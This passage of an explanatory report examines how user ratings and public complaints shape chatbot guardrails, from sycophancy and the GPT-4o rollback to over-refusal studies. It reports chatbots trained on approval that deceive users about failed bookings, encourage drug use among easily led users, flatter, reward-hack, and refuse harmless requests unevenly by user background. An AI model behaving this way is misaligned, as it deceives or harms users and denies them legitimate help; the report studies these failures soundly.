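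This difference is roughly what we would expect if ratings reflect only the harms that users notice. Among the cases the researchers found in ordinary traffic, most users who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, even though some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Users who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted knew what had gone wrong. However, part of the difference comes from the method. The classifier often identified a distorted action from the user's expression of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Someone who regretted the message a week later but never returned to say so would not count as a case.

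Sharma and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the distortion. Nobody knows whether the same users would have rated a more careful answer just as highly.

The mix of people who rate may also have changed. The share of rated conversations with such potential rose over the period, steeply around June 2025, and the researchers couldn't tell why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings. Better models could also have caused the rise. If 95 of every 100 ratings concern faulty code and 5 concern relationships, and improvements halve the number about code, the share about relationships nearly doubles, to just under 10 per cent, even though nobody has behaved differently in those conversations. The mix of subjects could also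 distort the comparison with the average, since negative ratings of faulty code lower the average. However, the researchers found the same pattern of approval within every subject area, which makes it less likely that the mix of subjects explains the pattern.

The finding therefore seems to be fairly solid evidence of which users approve. It doesn't show that those users were harmed, since the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm.

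### Training on simulated approval

Developers can also train a model on its ratings, which changes how it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from fixed rules, paid raters, a second model that imitates those raters, or users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

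*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when users' approval is the only reward. The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. A larger model wrote about 128,000 conversation openings in four settings. The chatbot talked like a therapist with users tempted by drugs, theft or violence. It tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. It advised users who were undecided about doing something harmful, such as taking up smoking. It also answered political questions from users whose opinions were easy to guess.

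Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations using Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each conversation. They repeated the cycle with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged users to give in to the temptation they had described. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through. The adviser left out the drawbacks of the harmful step, and the political chatbot agreed with views, however extreme they were. Google's Gemma-2 models produced the same result, including a model more than three times the size of the original.

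In these first runs every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users had background notes implying that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it indulged them. The others had notes implying independence, and they approved of sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model encouraged drug use or violence in that group and gave proper advice to nearly everyone else. This happened even when the notes didn't describe the gameable users as gullible, so other cues in the text were enough for the model to distinguish them.

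The other 98 per cent of users couldn't outvote this small group, because the model could give different users different answers. Encouraging everyone to take drugs would have displeased the 98 per cent. Encouraging only the users whose messages resembled those of past approvers earned the highest total reward, because it pleased the 2 per cent and lost no reward from anyone else, and more ratings from the majority wouldn't have changed that.

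For the same reason, average results did not reveal the problem. The researchers ran published tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. When 2 per cent of the users in training were gameable, the trained models scored the same as the original model, because general-purpose tests contain few prompts that resemble a gameable user's messages and the models behaved well on the rest.

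Neither of the two main remedies was reliable. The researchers mixed standard safety examples into every round, up to 75 per cent of the training data. That improved the models' scores on the published tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, so the scores would have given a developer more confidence in a model that was hardly safer. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a detailed set of principles, a five-point scale of harm with a low threshold, and a version that trained the chatbot against the vetoed conversations. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every case. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.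 The veto model had more trouble detecting that fault.

The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce this kind of failure without any bad intent by the developer, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers chose the 2 per cent figure, and nobody has measured how many real users would reward harmful encouragement. The simulated users also responded far more consistently than people who rate one message in several hundred. The researchers concede that the smoking scenario and others like it were unrealistic, and they ran no trial with real users because it would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The models were small and are now old. However, a commercial chatbot has far more conversations to learn from, and one that remembers past chats has many cues about which users are easily led.

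### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months later, OpenAI trained a model on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and got a milder version of the problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

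The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already combined several rewards, for qualities such as correctness and safety. Its early assessment is that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and brought in newer data, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

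OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good before release. The company had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old version. The users liked the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, and has since called this the wrong decision.

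Random assignment in an A/B test makes the two groups of users alike, so the new model caused any difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But those ratings measure approval, so testing more users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the update.

Users also helped to undo the update. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began to restore the old version, which took about a day. Hundreds of millions of people had the update by then. Many people found the flattery obvious, and some users objected. If the model had flattered only the users who responded well to it, as in the simulations, far fewer people would have had a reason to object, and OpenAI might have kept seeing good ratings.

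OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy before release, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and judge satisfaction over a longer period. The longer period would catch harms that users come to recognise, but would do little about unrecognised ones, such as the false beliefs in Anthropic's data.

### Hearts at Meta

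The closest thing to a test of the simulations on real users comes from Meta. Han and colleagues trained a reward model, which predicts how people will judge an answer, on a million messages from Meta's chatbot, a tenth of which had received a heart. Its predictions closely tracked the number of hearts received by each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

The reward model had learned the same bias against refusals that Pasch found among Arena voters. It sometimes gave low scores to entirely proper refusals, because users seldom give refusals a heart. Filtering such examples out of the data barely helped, so the researchers decided to rely on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

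They then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three were rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million real prompts. Hearts rose by about 10 per cent with the 0.1 weight and 28 per cent with the 0.3 weight. Since the starting rate was one message in a thousand, the larger gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score fell by about 4 per cent with the 0.1 weight and 16 per cent with the 0.3 weight, and safety scores fell somewhat with both.

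The chatbot became more cheerful, but it also said goodbye more often. People often attach a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to have one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent in the most heavily trained version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly in the middle of a conversation. Developers call this reward hacking, where training raises the score in a way that doesn't serve the score's purpose.

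A stray "bye" is easy to spot and does no harm. The hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship, where a user's approval is the weakest evidence of whether the conversation did any good. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation, so we can't tell whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently. Their results support the simulated finding that training on approval produces behaviour nobody asked for, to the detriment of other goals. They don't show whether the more alarming finding, the targeting of a small minority, holds outside the laboratory.

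### Reward models that stand between users and training

Few developers would now train a model only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Most use a reward model, trained mainly on the judgements of people other than those users and often on written principles as well. Sharma and colleagues tested whether this removes the problem. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations in which a user invites Claude to confirm a belief or make a decision, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a bad response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote up to 32 answers to each, and the researchers, using a reward model of the kind used to train Claude, which gives higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, selected the answer with the highest score. If the reward model scored distorting answers higher, they would be selected more often as the number of candidates grew.

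The rate hardly changed. Users who clicked thumbs-up had appeared to favour the distorting answers. The reward model did not favour them, but it didn't consistently penalise them either. The test used artificial prompts, and the model that graded the answers sometimes classified near-identical responses differently. The result is therefore limited evidence, but it suggests that such training has little effect on how common this fault is.

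Reward models can also be stricter than users would like. Zheng and colleagues tested five publicly available reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, on the same kinds of response that their participants had rated. The models often ranked partial compliance last, although participants had preferred it to every other form of refusal, and several ranked flat refusal first when the motive was malicious. Their rankings also differed on a set of harmful-sounding requests, where two models ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, while others placed it lower. Replacing users' ratings with a reward model changes whose preferences shape the guardrail, and if two developers pick different reward models, one guardrail may be too strict and the other too lenient.

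## Public complaints about refusals and restrictions

Unlike a thumbs-down, a post on X, an app review or a letter to a regulator usually includes an explanation of what went wrong. Companies can learn more about a fault from these complaints than from ratings, but the complaints come from a smaller and probably less typical group of users. Researchers have closely studied one case, the protest over GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew twice.

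### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Within hours, users were posting petitions and testimonials, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

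Safety was part of this dispute almost from the start, although replacing a model is not in itself a guardrail. OpenAI had to reverse an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users. In August the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so it had probably meant to reduce some of what the protesters missed. In September OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed later that month that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Users who had won GPT-4o back could now lose it during the emotional conversations for which many of them valued it. Altman's promise to relax the mental-health restrictions followed in October.

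### Who posted, and about what

Three researchers have coded samples of the posts. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covers the first two days after the withdrawal, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers nine days, and Wu's sample covers eight months.

| | Naito | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 150 | 1,482 | 61,846 |
| Period | 8–9 August 2025 | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
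| Languages | Japanese, English | English | 38 languages |
| Accounts | Not given | 381 | 6,270 |
| Coded by | The author and GPT-5 | Two people | GPT-4o mini |
| Posts voicing attachment | 78% of Japanese, 38% of English | 27% | 15%, as a reason to keep the model |

The shares in the last row differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Naito assigned each post to one category and, when in doubt, chose the more emotional one. Wu counted only posts that used trust, emotional support or the relationship as an argument for keeping GPT-4o, and left out the 7 per cent of posts that were too vague to code.

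Lai also looked for people who depended on GPT-4o in their work, such as one who called it "my partner in my creative business" and described its sudden removal as a huge blow. About 13 per cent of posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, and 6 per cent expressed both this and attachment. The 13 per cent probably overstates dependence for work, because Lai's codebook also counts feeling validated and understood as instrumental dependency. That description fit 143 posts, while only 55, or 4 per cent, were about productivity or automating tasks. Well over half of the posts matched none of Lai's ten codes.

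Complaints about loss of choice are harder to count. Lai searched the posts by computer for set phrases and found 72, about 5 per cent, in which users said outright that OpenAI had taken a choice away. This is a low estimate, because the search caught at most about a sixth of the posts that human readers had marked. Users' rights came up in 16 (52 per cent) of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", compared with 15 per cent of posts with little or no mention of choice. Lai regards the pattern as only suggestive, because so few posts used the strongest wording.

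In Wu's larger sample, protesters made demands in some 27,560 posts. They asked OpenAI to keep or restore GPT-4o in 42 per cent of these posts, and asked for more control over which model they used in 20 per cent. About 21 per cent contained objections to interventions in the model's behaviour, a category that covers routing, safety mechanisms and other restrictions. This is the closest any of the three studies comes to a count of complaints about guardrails, and it amounts to a tenth of all the posts Wu could code. The most common demand, at 46 per cent, was for OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them. OpenAI could have met much of that demand without loosening any rules, so it would be a mistake to read the protest only as a call for fewer restrictions.

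All these figures are shares of posts, and a few people wrote many of them. In Lai's sample, more than half the accounts posted once, while the busiest posted 79 times. The ten busiest accounts wrote 416 posts, or 28 per cent of the total. That is more than twice the number that voiced instrumental dependency, so the concerns of ten people could have shifted any of Lai's percentages considerably. Wu's accounts averaged almost ten posts each, even excluding replies and reposts, but Wu doesn't report how unevenly they posted.

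Wu's 6,270 accounts amount to about one for every 80,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. The number who minded losing GPT-4o must have been larger, since most unhappy customers don't protest in public, but the posts don't show whether it was ten times larger or a thousand. Wu accepts that the sample can't represent GPT-4o users in general. Lai says the same about users who didn't post, and adds that people on social media may exaggerate their grief or anger for an audience.

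The coding also adds some uncertainty. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sorted the posts in Wu's study. A person who re-read 200 of them agreed moderately well with a panel of five models about the reasons users gave, but Wu hasn't yet tested the coding of demands this way.

Naito attributes the gap between Japanese and English posts to culture, arguing that Japanese people tend to define themselves more through their relationships. The gap could also reflect differences in who posted. Nearly a third of the English posts fitted no category, often because they were memes or in-jokes, compared with 14 per cent of the Japanese ones. When these uncategorised posts are excluded, attachment appears in 91 per cent of the Japanese sample and 56 per cent of the English, so joking explains only a small part of the gap. It is unclear whether Japanese users were more attached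 to GPT-4o or whether attached users in Japan were more inclined to post about it. Naito limits the findings to the platforms, search terms and days studied, but a company that read only the English posts would still have formed a different idea of what its users had lost.

### Checking the complaint against the models

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy and were "cold" or "robotic". Because this claim is about how models behave, researchers can test it without knowing how many people believe it. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) used 14 scripted conversations, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. The subjects included grief, panic attacks, self-harm and romantic attachment to the chatbot. They sent each script five times to GPT-4o, to o4-mini, a reasoning model from the generation in between, and to GPT-5-mini, a smaller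 model in the GPT-5 family. An automated judge then scored all 2,100 answers from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the other two were not. GPT-5-mini scored higher for recognising a crisis, and GPT-4o scored higher for the safety of its advice. In a script where a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis in its second and third answers, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the script about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.7 for the safety of its advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.6.

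If these scores are right, the protesters were defending a model that missed more crises, and they would have had little chance of noticing. The newer model was also more willing to give advice, so it wasn't simply stricter. The scoring rules penalised that advice when the subject called for a professional, but people who want fewer refusals might count it as an improvement.

The study doesn't show that the complaint was false. All three models had a median of 9 out of 10 for empathy, which left little room for one to score much higher than another. The scores came from a tool sold by a company that the first author founded, and no human rater checked them. The study also tested GPT-5-mini, but it was GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The scripts gave the models no shared history with the user, although a familiar character, built up over months, was a large part of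 what people said they had lost. What the protesters called empathy may have been warmth, humour or a way of talking they were used to.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that users remembered its best moments. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it drew no comparable protest. They answer that few members of the public used o4-mini, which is plausible but untested. A more direct test would show the people who complained two unlabelled answers to one of their own old messages, one from each model. If they reliably preferred GPT-4o's answers, the complaint would have a basis in the model's behaviour, even if "empathy" described it badly. The test still wouldn't show whether GPT-4o had been good for them.

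Complaints about refusals are easier to check, because a refusal is usually visible in the text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes automated tests on material mainly from Wikipedia, little of which should have broken any content policy. The models gave inconsistent reasons for refusing similar content, and GPT-5 cited content policy markedly more often. Newer models such as GPT-5 also gave answers that appeared to comply but didn't do what the user had asked. Such answers probably draw few complaints, like the partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues tested.

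### Blocked requests

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, studied complaints about individual blocks. They searched seven Reddit forums for words such as "censor", "refuse" and "guardrail". The forums covered six tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and the image generator Midjourney. After discarding irrelevant results, they had 1,123 posts, mostly about creative work. They analysed a random sample of 130 posts, together with 3,839 comments.

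Users of five of the six tools described blocks on harmless requests. When one user wanted a portrait, the filter rejected the word "headshot", presumably because it can also mean a shooting. Users of five tools also described inconsistent decisions. Copilot's image generator blocked a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married but allowed one of Nightwing and Starfire, two other comic-book heroes, doing the same. Another user received so many warnings "for nothing" that they stopped using the tool. The posts also contained many examples of filters stopping pornography, scams and hate speech, and users of three tools said they were glad of it.

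Public complaints are most useful for identifying specific faults, as the "headshot" complaint did. A developer can reproduce that fault in a minute, and the people who wrote the filter's tests may never have thought of the word. Users' objections to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 were useful in the same way. One accurate complaint establishes that such a fault exists, even if the person who made it is unusual.

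Public complaints alone cannot show how often a filter wrongly blocks requests, or what else would get through if the developer loosened it. Gao and colleagues report how many tools drew each complaint, which suggests that over-blocking is common to most products but does not measure how many requests it affects. Their search terms also favoured complaints about blocking, because someone harmed by an answer that a chatbot did give has no reason to write "censor" or "refuse". The evidence that filters work has a similar gap, since it comes from people whose requests were stopped, and a user who succeeded in making a fraudulent image has good reason not to post about it.

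Some of these users may have posted on Reddit because they had no better place to complain. Gao and colleagues also read the published policies of 14 tools in late 2024. Only five explained how to report harmful output in general, rather than just copyright breaches. Only five clearly described a way to appeal without legal action, and most of those appeals were for suspended accounts, not blocked requests. According to the University of Chicago, where the researchers work, they recommend warnings instead of outright blocks where possible and a larger role for users in reports and appeals. A proper appeals channel would also improve the evidence, because the company could see the request and judge whether the block was a mistake.

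App stores give every user a place to complain. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps*, AlMulla, Assi and Hassan (2025) used a language model to sort more than a million Google Play reviews of 171 apps by subject. Reviews about content policy and censorship averaged 2.5 stars out of 5. In a sample the researchers coded by hand, 29 per cent complained that the app had blocked harmless prompts and 23 per cent that it wouldn't write mature or violent stories. Only 6 per cent said that the filters let too much through.

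Complaints that filters were too strict outnumbered complaints that they were too loose by almost nine to one. The sample contained only about a hundred reviews, so the smaller group may have been half a dozen people. The ratio also leaves out users who were harmed by an answer they liked. Reviews about emotional connection with a chatbot, a separate category, were 95 per cent positive, though 6 per cent raised worries such as addiction or isolation. Reviews on this subject averaged 4.7 stars on Google Play but 3.8 on Apple's App Store, where reviewers more often mentioned addiction and harm to mental health. AlMulla and colleagues compared versions of the same apps, so much of the difference probably comes from who writes reviews in each store.

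Developers have also become more responsive to complaints about content policy and less responsive to those about emotional connection. They answered 3 per cent of reviews about content policy in 2019 and 20 per cent in 2026. For reviews about emotional connection, the rate fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to below 2 per cent after 2024, although worries about dependence were growing. AlMulla and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on problems they can act on, and a blocked prompt is easier to fix than a user's loneliness. People complain more when they expect a result, so the difference in reply rates could widen the existing gap between the numbers of each kind of complaint.

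### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, receives a different mixture of complaints. It stores them in Consumer Sentinel, a database for sharing information with law enforcement and helping to warn the public about fraud trends. FedScoop, a news site that covers the US government, obtained complaints about several AI systems, including allegations that chatbots had joked about sexually assaulting children and produced antisemitic remarks. The FTC released a year's complaints about ChatGPT, 93 in total, in response to a freedom-of-information request for Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation*.

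Some complaints were ordinary consumer grievances about hard-to-cancel subscriptions or fake ChatGPT sites. Others blamed bad instructions from ChatGPT for a sick puppy and for skin burned while cleaning a washing machine. Most of those Gizmodo printed allege psychological harm. A Virginia user in their early sixties wrote that ChatGPT had presented an assassination plot against them as real, and that fear had kept them awake for more than 24 hours. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, that he shouldn't take his prescribed medication and that his parents were dangerous. She hadn't contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number.

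Complaints like these, about permissive outputs, are rare in the #keep4o posts and the Reddit sample. Gizmodo describes none about refusals, although it printed only a few of the 93 in full. The letters also show that someone has to recognise such a harm before it produces a complaint. The son in Utah was in no position to report a chatbot that was feeding his delusion, so his mother had to discover it. A Florida user complained about a prolonged experience of apparent intimacy and spiritual guidance only after realising that it was, in the writer's words, "generated synthetically".

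The FTC had removed the complainants' names, so Gizmodo couldn't verify their accounts. Some of the letters are also hard to assess because their writers may be seriously unwell. One user in North Carolina, for example, accuses OpenAI of stealing a "soulprint" and using it to update ChatGPT. That letter is poor evidence of what the chatbot did. Someone would have to read the conversations and know something about the user's earlier health to tell whether ChatGPT started the delusion, made it worse or had no effect on it.

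Lai found almost 16 times as many English posts with one hashtag in nine days as the FTC received complaints about ChatGPT in a year. Posting takes seconds and reaches a sympathetic audience, and one account posted 79 times. Filing an FTC complaint takes longer, and the agency doesn't reply to each one. The difference in numbers is therefore a poor measure of how many people each problem affected, and it doesn't show how badly they were affected. If the mother in Utah was right about what ChatGPT told her son, the fault she reported is more serious than a great many blocked pictures, and OpenAI would have good reason to look for similar cases in its own records.

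## People harmed by refusals who do not complain

The users who protested over GPT-4o knew what they had lost and which company had taken it away. Many people who are refused an answer are less able to object. Someone who asked about suicide, a drug or a violent partner may be too ashamed to tell anyone they asked. A user who was refused because of what a model inferred about their background can't know that another user got an answer. If these people come to harm, the developer is about as unlikely to hear of it as when a permissive answer harms someone.

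### Refusals in conversations about mental health

For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals in August 2025. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had encountered a refusal while looking for support. The users had all volunteered for the study, so this figure is weak evidence of how common refusals are.

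Users' feelings about a refusal depended partly on what they had expected. One man had read newspaper articles about people who talked to chatbots, and came to think of ChatGPT as a friend. When it declined to discuss something, he became angry and sad and felt he was "losing a friend". But another user, who saw the chatbot as a tool, still felt "kind of betrayed" when it wouldn't help during an online quarrel.

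Chatbots sometimes refused because they had misread a message. One user remarked that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and he should see a doctor. He felt unsupported and watched. A woman who used chatbots to save her limited energy for the people in her life felt ashamed the first time one told her outright that it couldn't discuss a subject. Over time she came to prefer blunt refusals to those that steered her elsewhere, because she could at least tell what was happening. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, who had nothing at stake, had preferred to be steered elsewhere.

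The professionals generally supported referring people to human care, because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will take a chatbot's advice. But one warned that a depressed user might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Referral helped some users more than others. The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, and noted that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The woman who preferred blunt refusals was reluctant to call 988, the American crisis line, because it had once checked her location and she knew a call could bring the police to her door.

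Some users accepted the refusal, though one still felt that "nobody could help me". Another switched to Google's Gemini. Tang and colleagues describe no complaints to the developer. In a company's records, each of these reactions could look like a conversation that ended.

The interviews show that refusals distressed several people, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone's health suffered. Survey participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.6 and professionals 4.1, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The examples came mainly from news reports and Reddit, which over-represent bad experiences, so a fairer selection might have scored higher.

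The wording of refusals may discourage complaints. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. Most of the models usually justified a refusal by calling the request wrong, rather than by citing their own limits or the company's rules. A user who is told that a question was improper seems unlikely to complain to the company. This is a guess, since the study didn't examine users, and models may word their refusals of innocent requests more gently.

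### When only the user changes

Users cannot detect some unfair refusals from their own conversations alone. To find them, researchers send a model the same request repeatedly, changing only the description of the person asking. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 and found that refusal rates varied with the user's stated age and gender. They also varied with the user's favourite sports team, apparently because the model inferred the user's politics from it.

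*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11 per cent of the time when the biography described a foreigner with little education and poor English, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. For less educated users and some foreign ones, Claude refused questions on subjects including female health, reproductive anatomy and drugs. It sometimes explained that the question lay outside the user's experience in a "small village". Claude answered many of the same questions correctly for other users, so these were over-refusals. The biographies were partly caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

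More recent models also respond differently depending on who is asking. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested models on 176 harmless tasks that required software tools. Some versions of the tasks began with a generic biography of a project coordinator who likes films. Others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition" to that biography.

| Harmless tasks refused | No biography | Biography | Biography and condition |
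|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

For Opus, more than half of the increase came from the bland biography, and only about 8 points came from the disclosure of a mental-health condition. The added effect of the disclosure was modest across the models Yildirim tested, and not always statistically reliable. But if it holds in ordinary use, users would find it very hard to detect. A chatbot with memory could refuse someone more often for months because of one remark, and the user would see only a series of seemingly unrelated refusals.

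Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia and counted every failure to complete one as a refusal. By that measure, Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused, and Google's Gemma 3 was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a man who said he was Black than one who said he was White. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were explicit refusals, and the man who said he was White received the most of those (15). Nearly all the rest were evasions, such as requests for the full prompt, and the man who said he was Black received 630 of them. These evasions burden users, but they look more like confusion than a guardrail.

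Haq and Saldías also conclude that writing in dialect bypasses the model's safeguards, but their counts give this limited support. Both the dialect requests and the standard English requests used for comparison came without a biography. The model evaded 116 requests in African American English and 95 in standard English, so leaving out the biography seems to account for the drop in evasions. Only Singapore English had clearly fewer evasions than standard English, with 16.

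Refusals can also harm people outside the conversation. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models what to do about people in situations such as needing housing assistance. Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Llama's refusals may reflect sanctions on North Korea rather than nationality itself. If a housing officer relied on a model that refused such requests, an applicant could lose help because of a refusal they never saw.

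Audits of bias can easily miss this kind of harm because many discard refusals before scoring the answers. Kashif and colleagues restored the refusals and applied seven scoring methods, but none identified the disparity. Several scored a refusal as unbiased, so the group that the model refused more often appeared to be treated better. Counting refusals was also error-prone. A search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals that used a curly one, all of them about North Koreans, which made the North Korean refusal rate appear to be 1.15 times the American rate instead of 1.76 times.

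### Which subjects models refuse

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* examines moderation by subject. Every two weeks from July to September 2025, its automated system asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues.

| Share of pages refused | All subjects | Subjects sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
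| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American politicians, especially Joe Biden. About 70 per cent of its refusals cited the length of the text, although it repeated hundreds of pages longer than some it refused. Some of these refusals may therefore have had nothing to do with preventing harm, and the stated reason would not have helped users recognise this.

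The refusal rates also changed without any announcement. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's image in the world rose from 20 to 60 per cent, an increase of at most four pages, since each issue had at most ten. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20 per cent, and GPT-4.1 reached 30 per cent about a week later. GPT-5 newly refused "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion" on the grounds that they contained dangerous procedural details or dosages.

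A model's answers vary by chance, so the researchers repeated some of the requests 100 times with GPT-4.1. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page in the regular tests. The increase in refusals was therefore probably not due to chance. Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion pills that same week, but the researchers could only speculate about a connection.

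Few users ask a model to recite an encyclopaedia page, and a model that declines to recite one about medical abortion may still answer a woman's question about it. The monitoring therefore shows that a guardrail changed, but not that anyone went without information. A woman who did go without it would have had little reason to suspect that the same model would have helped her in August.

### People with few other places to ask

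A high refusal rate does less harm when people have alternatives. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on harmless requests about biological research. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5 per cent of them, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 per cent, but most of the others refused fewer than 7 per cent. A biologist can switch to one of those models, ask a colleague, or use their expertise to make a credible complaint.

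People who inject drugs may have nobody to ask how to do it more safely. In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots 12 questions about wheel filters, which remove particles and bacteria from dissolved tablets before injection. In July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT-4o answered all of them, but Llama 4 and a version of DeepSeek R1 declined to explain how to use the filter. Someone who asks how to use one has probably already decided to inject, and filters are associated with fewer infections, so the refusal very plausibly causes harm. But Choo and colleagues didn't follow any drug users, so they can't say whether harm occurred.

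Models usually answer such questions. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *HRIPBench*, put 2,160 drug-safety questions to 11 models, most of which answered nearly all of them. The main exception was Gemma 3, which gave a usable answer to a third of the questions about quantities such as doses, and to only 6 per cent when the researchers gave it reliable material to consult. Some of these failures may have been answers in the wrong format rather than refusals. GPT-4.1 answered every yes-or-no question about safety but got 12 per cent wrong, so some users would have been better off with a refusal.

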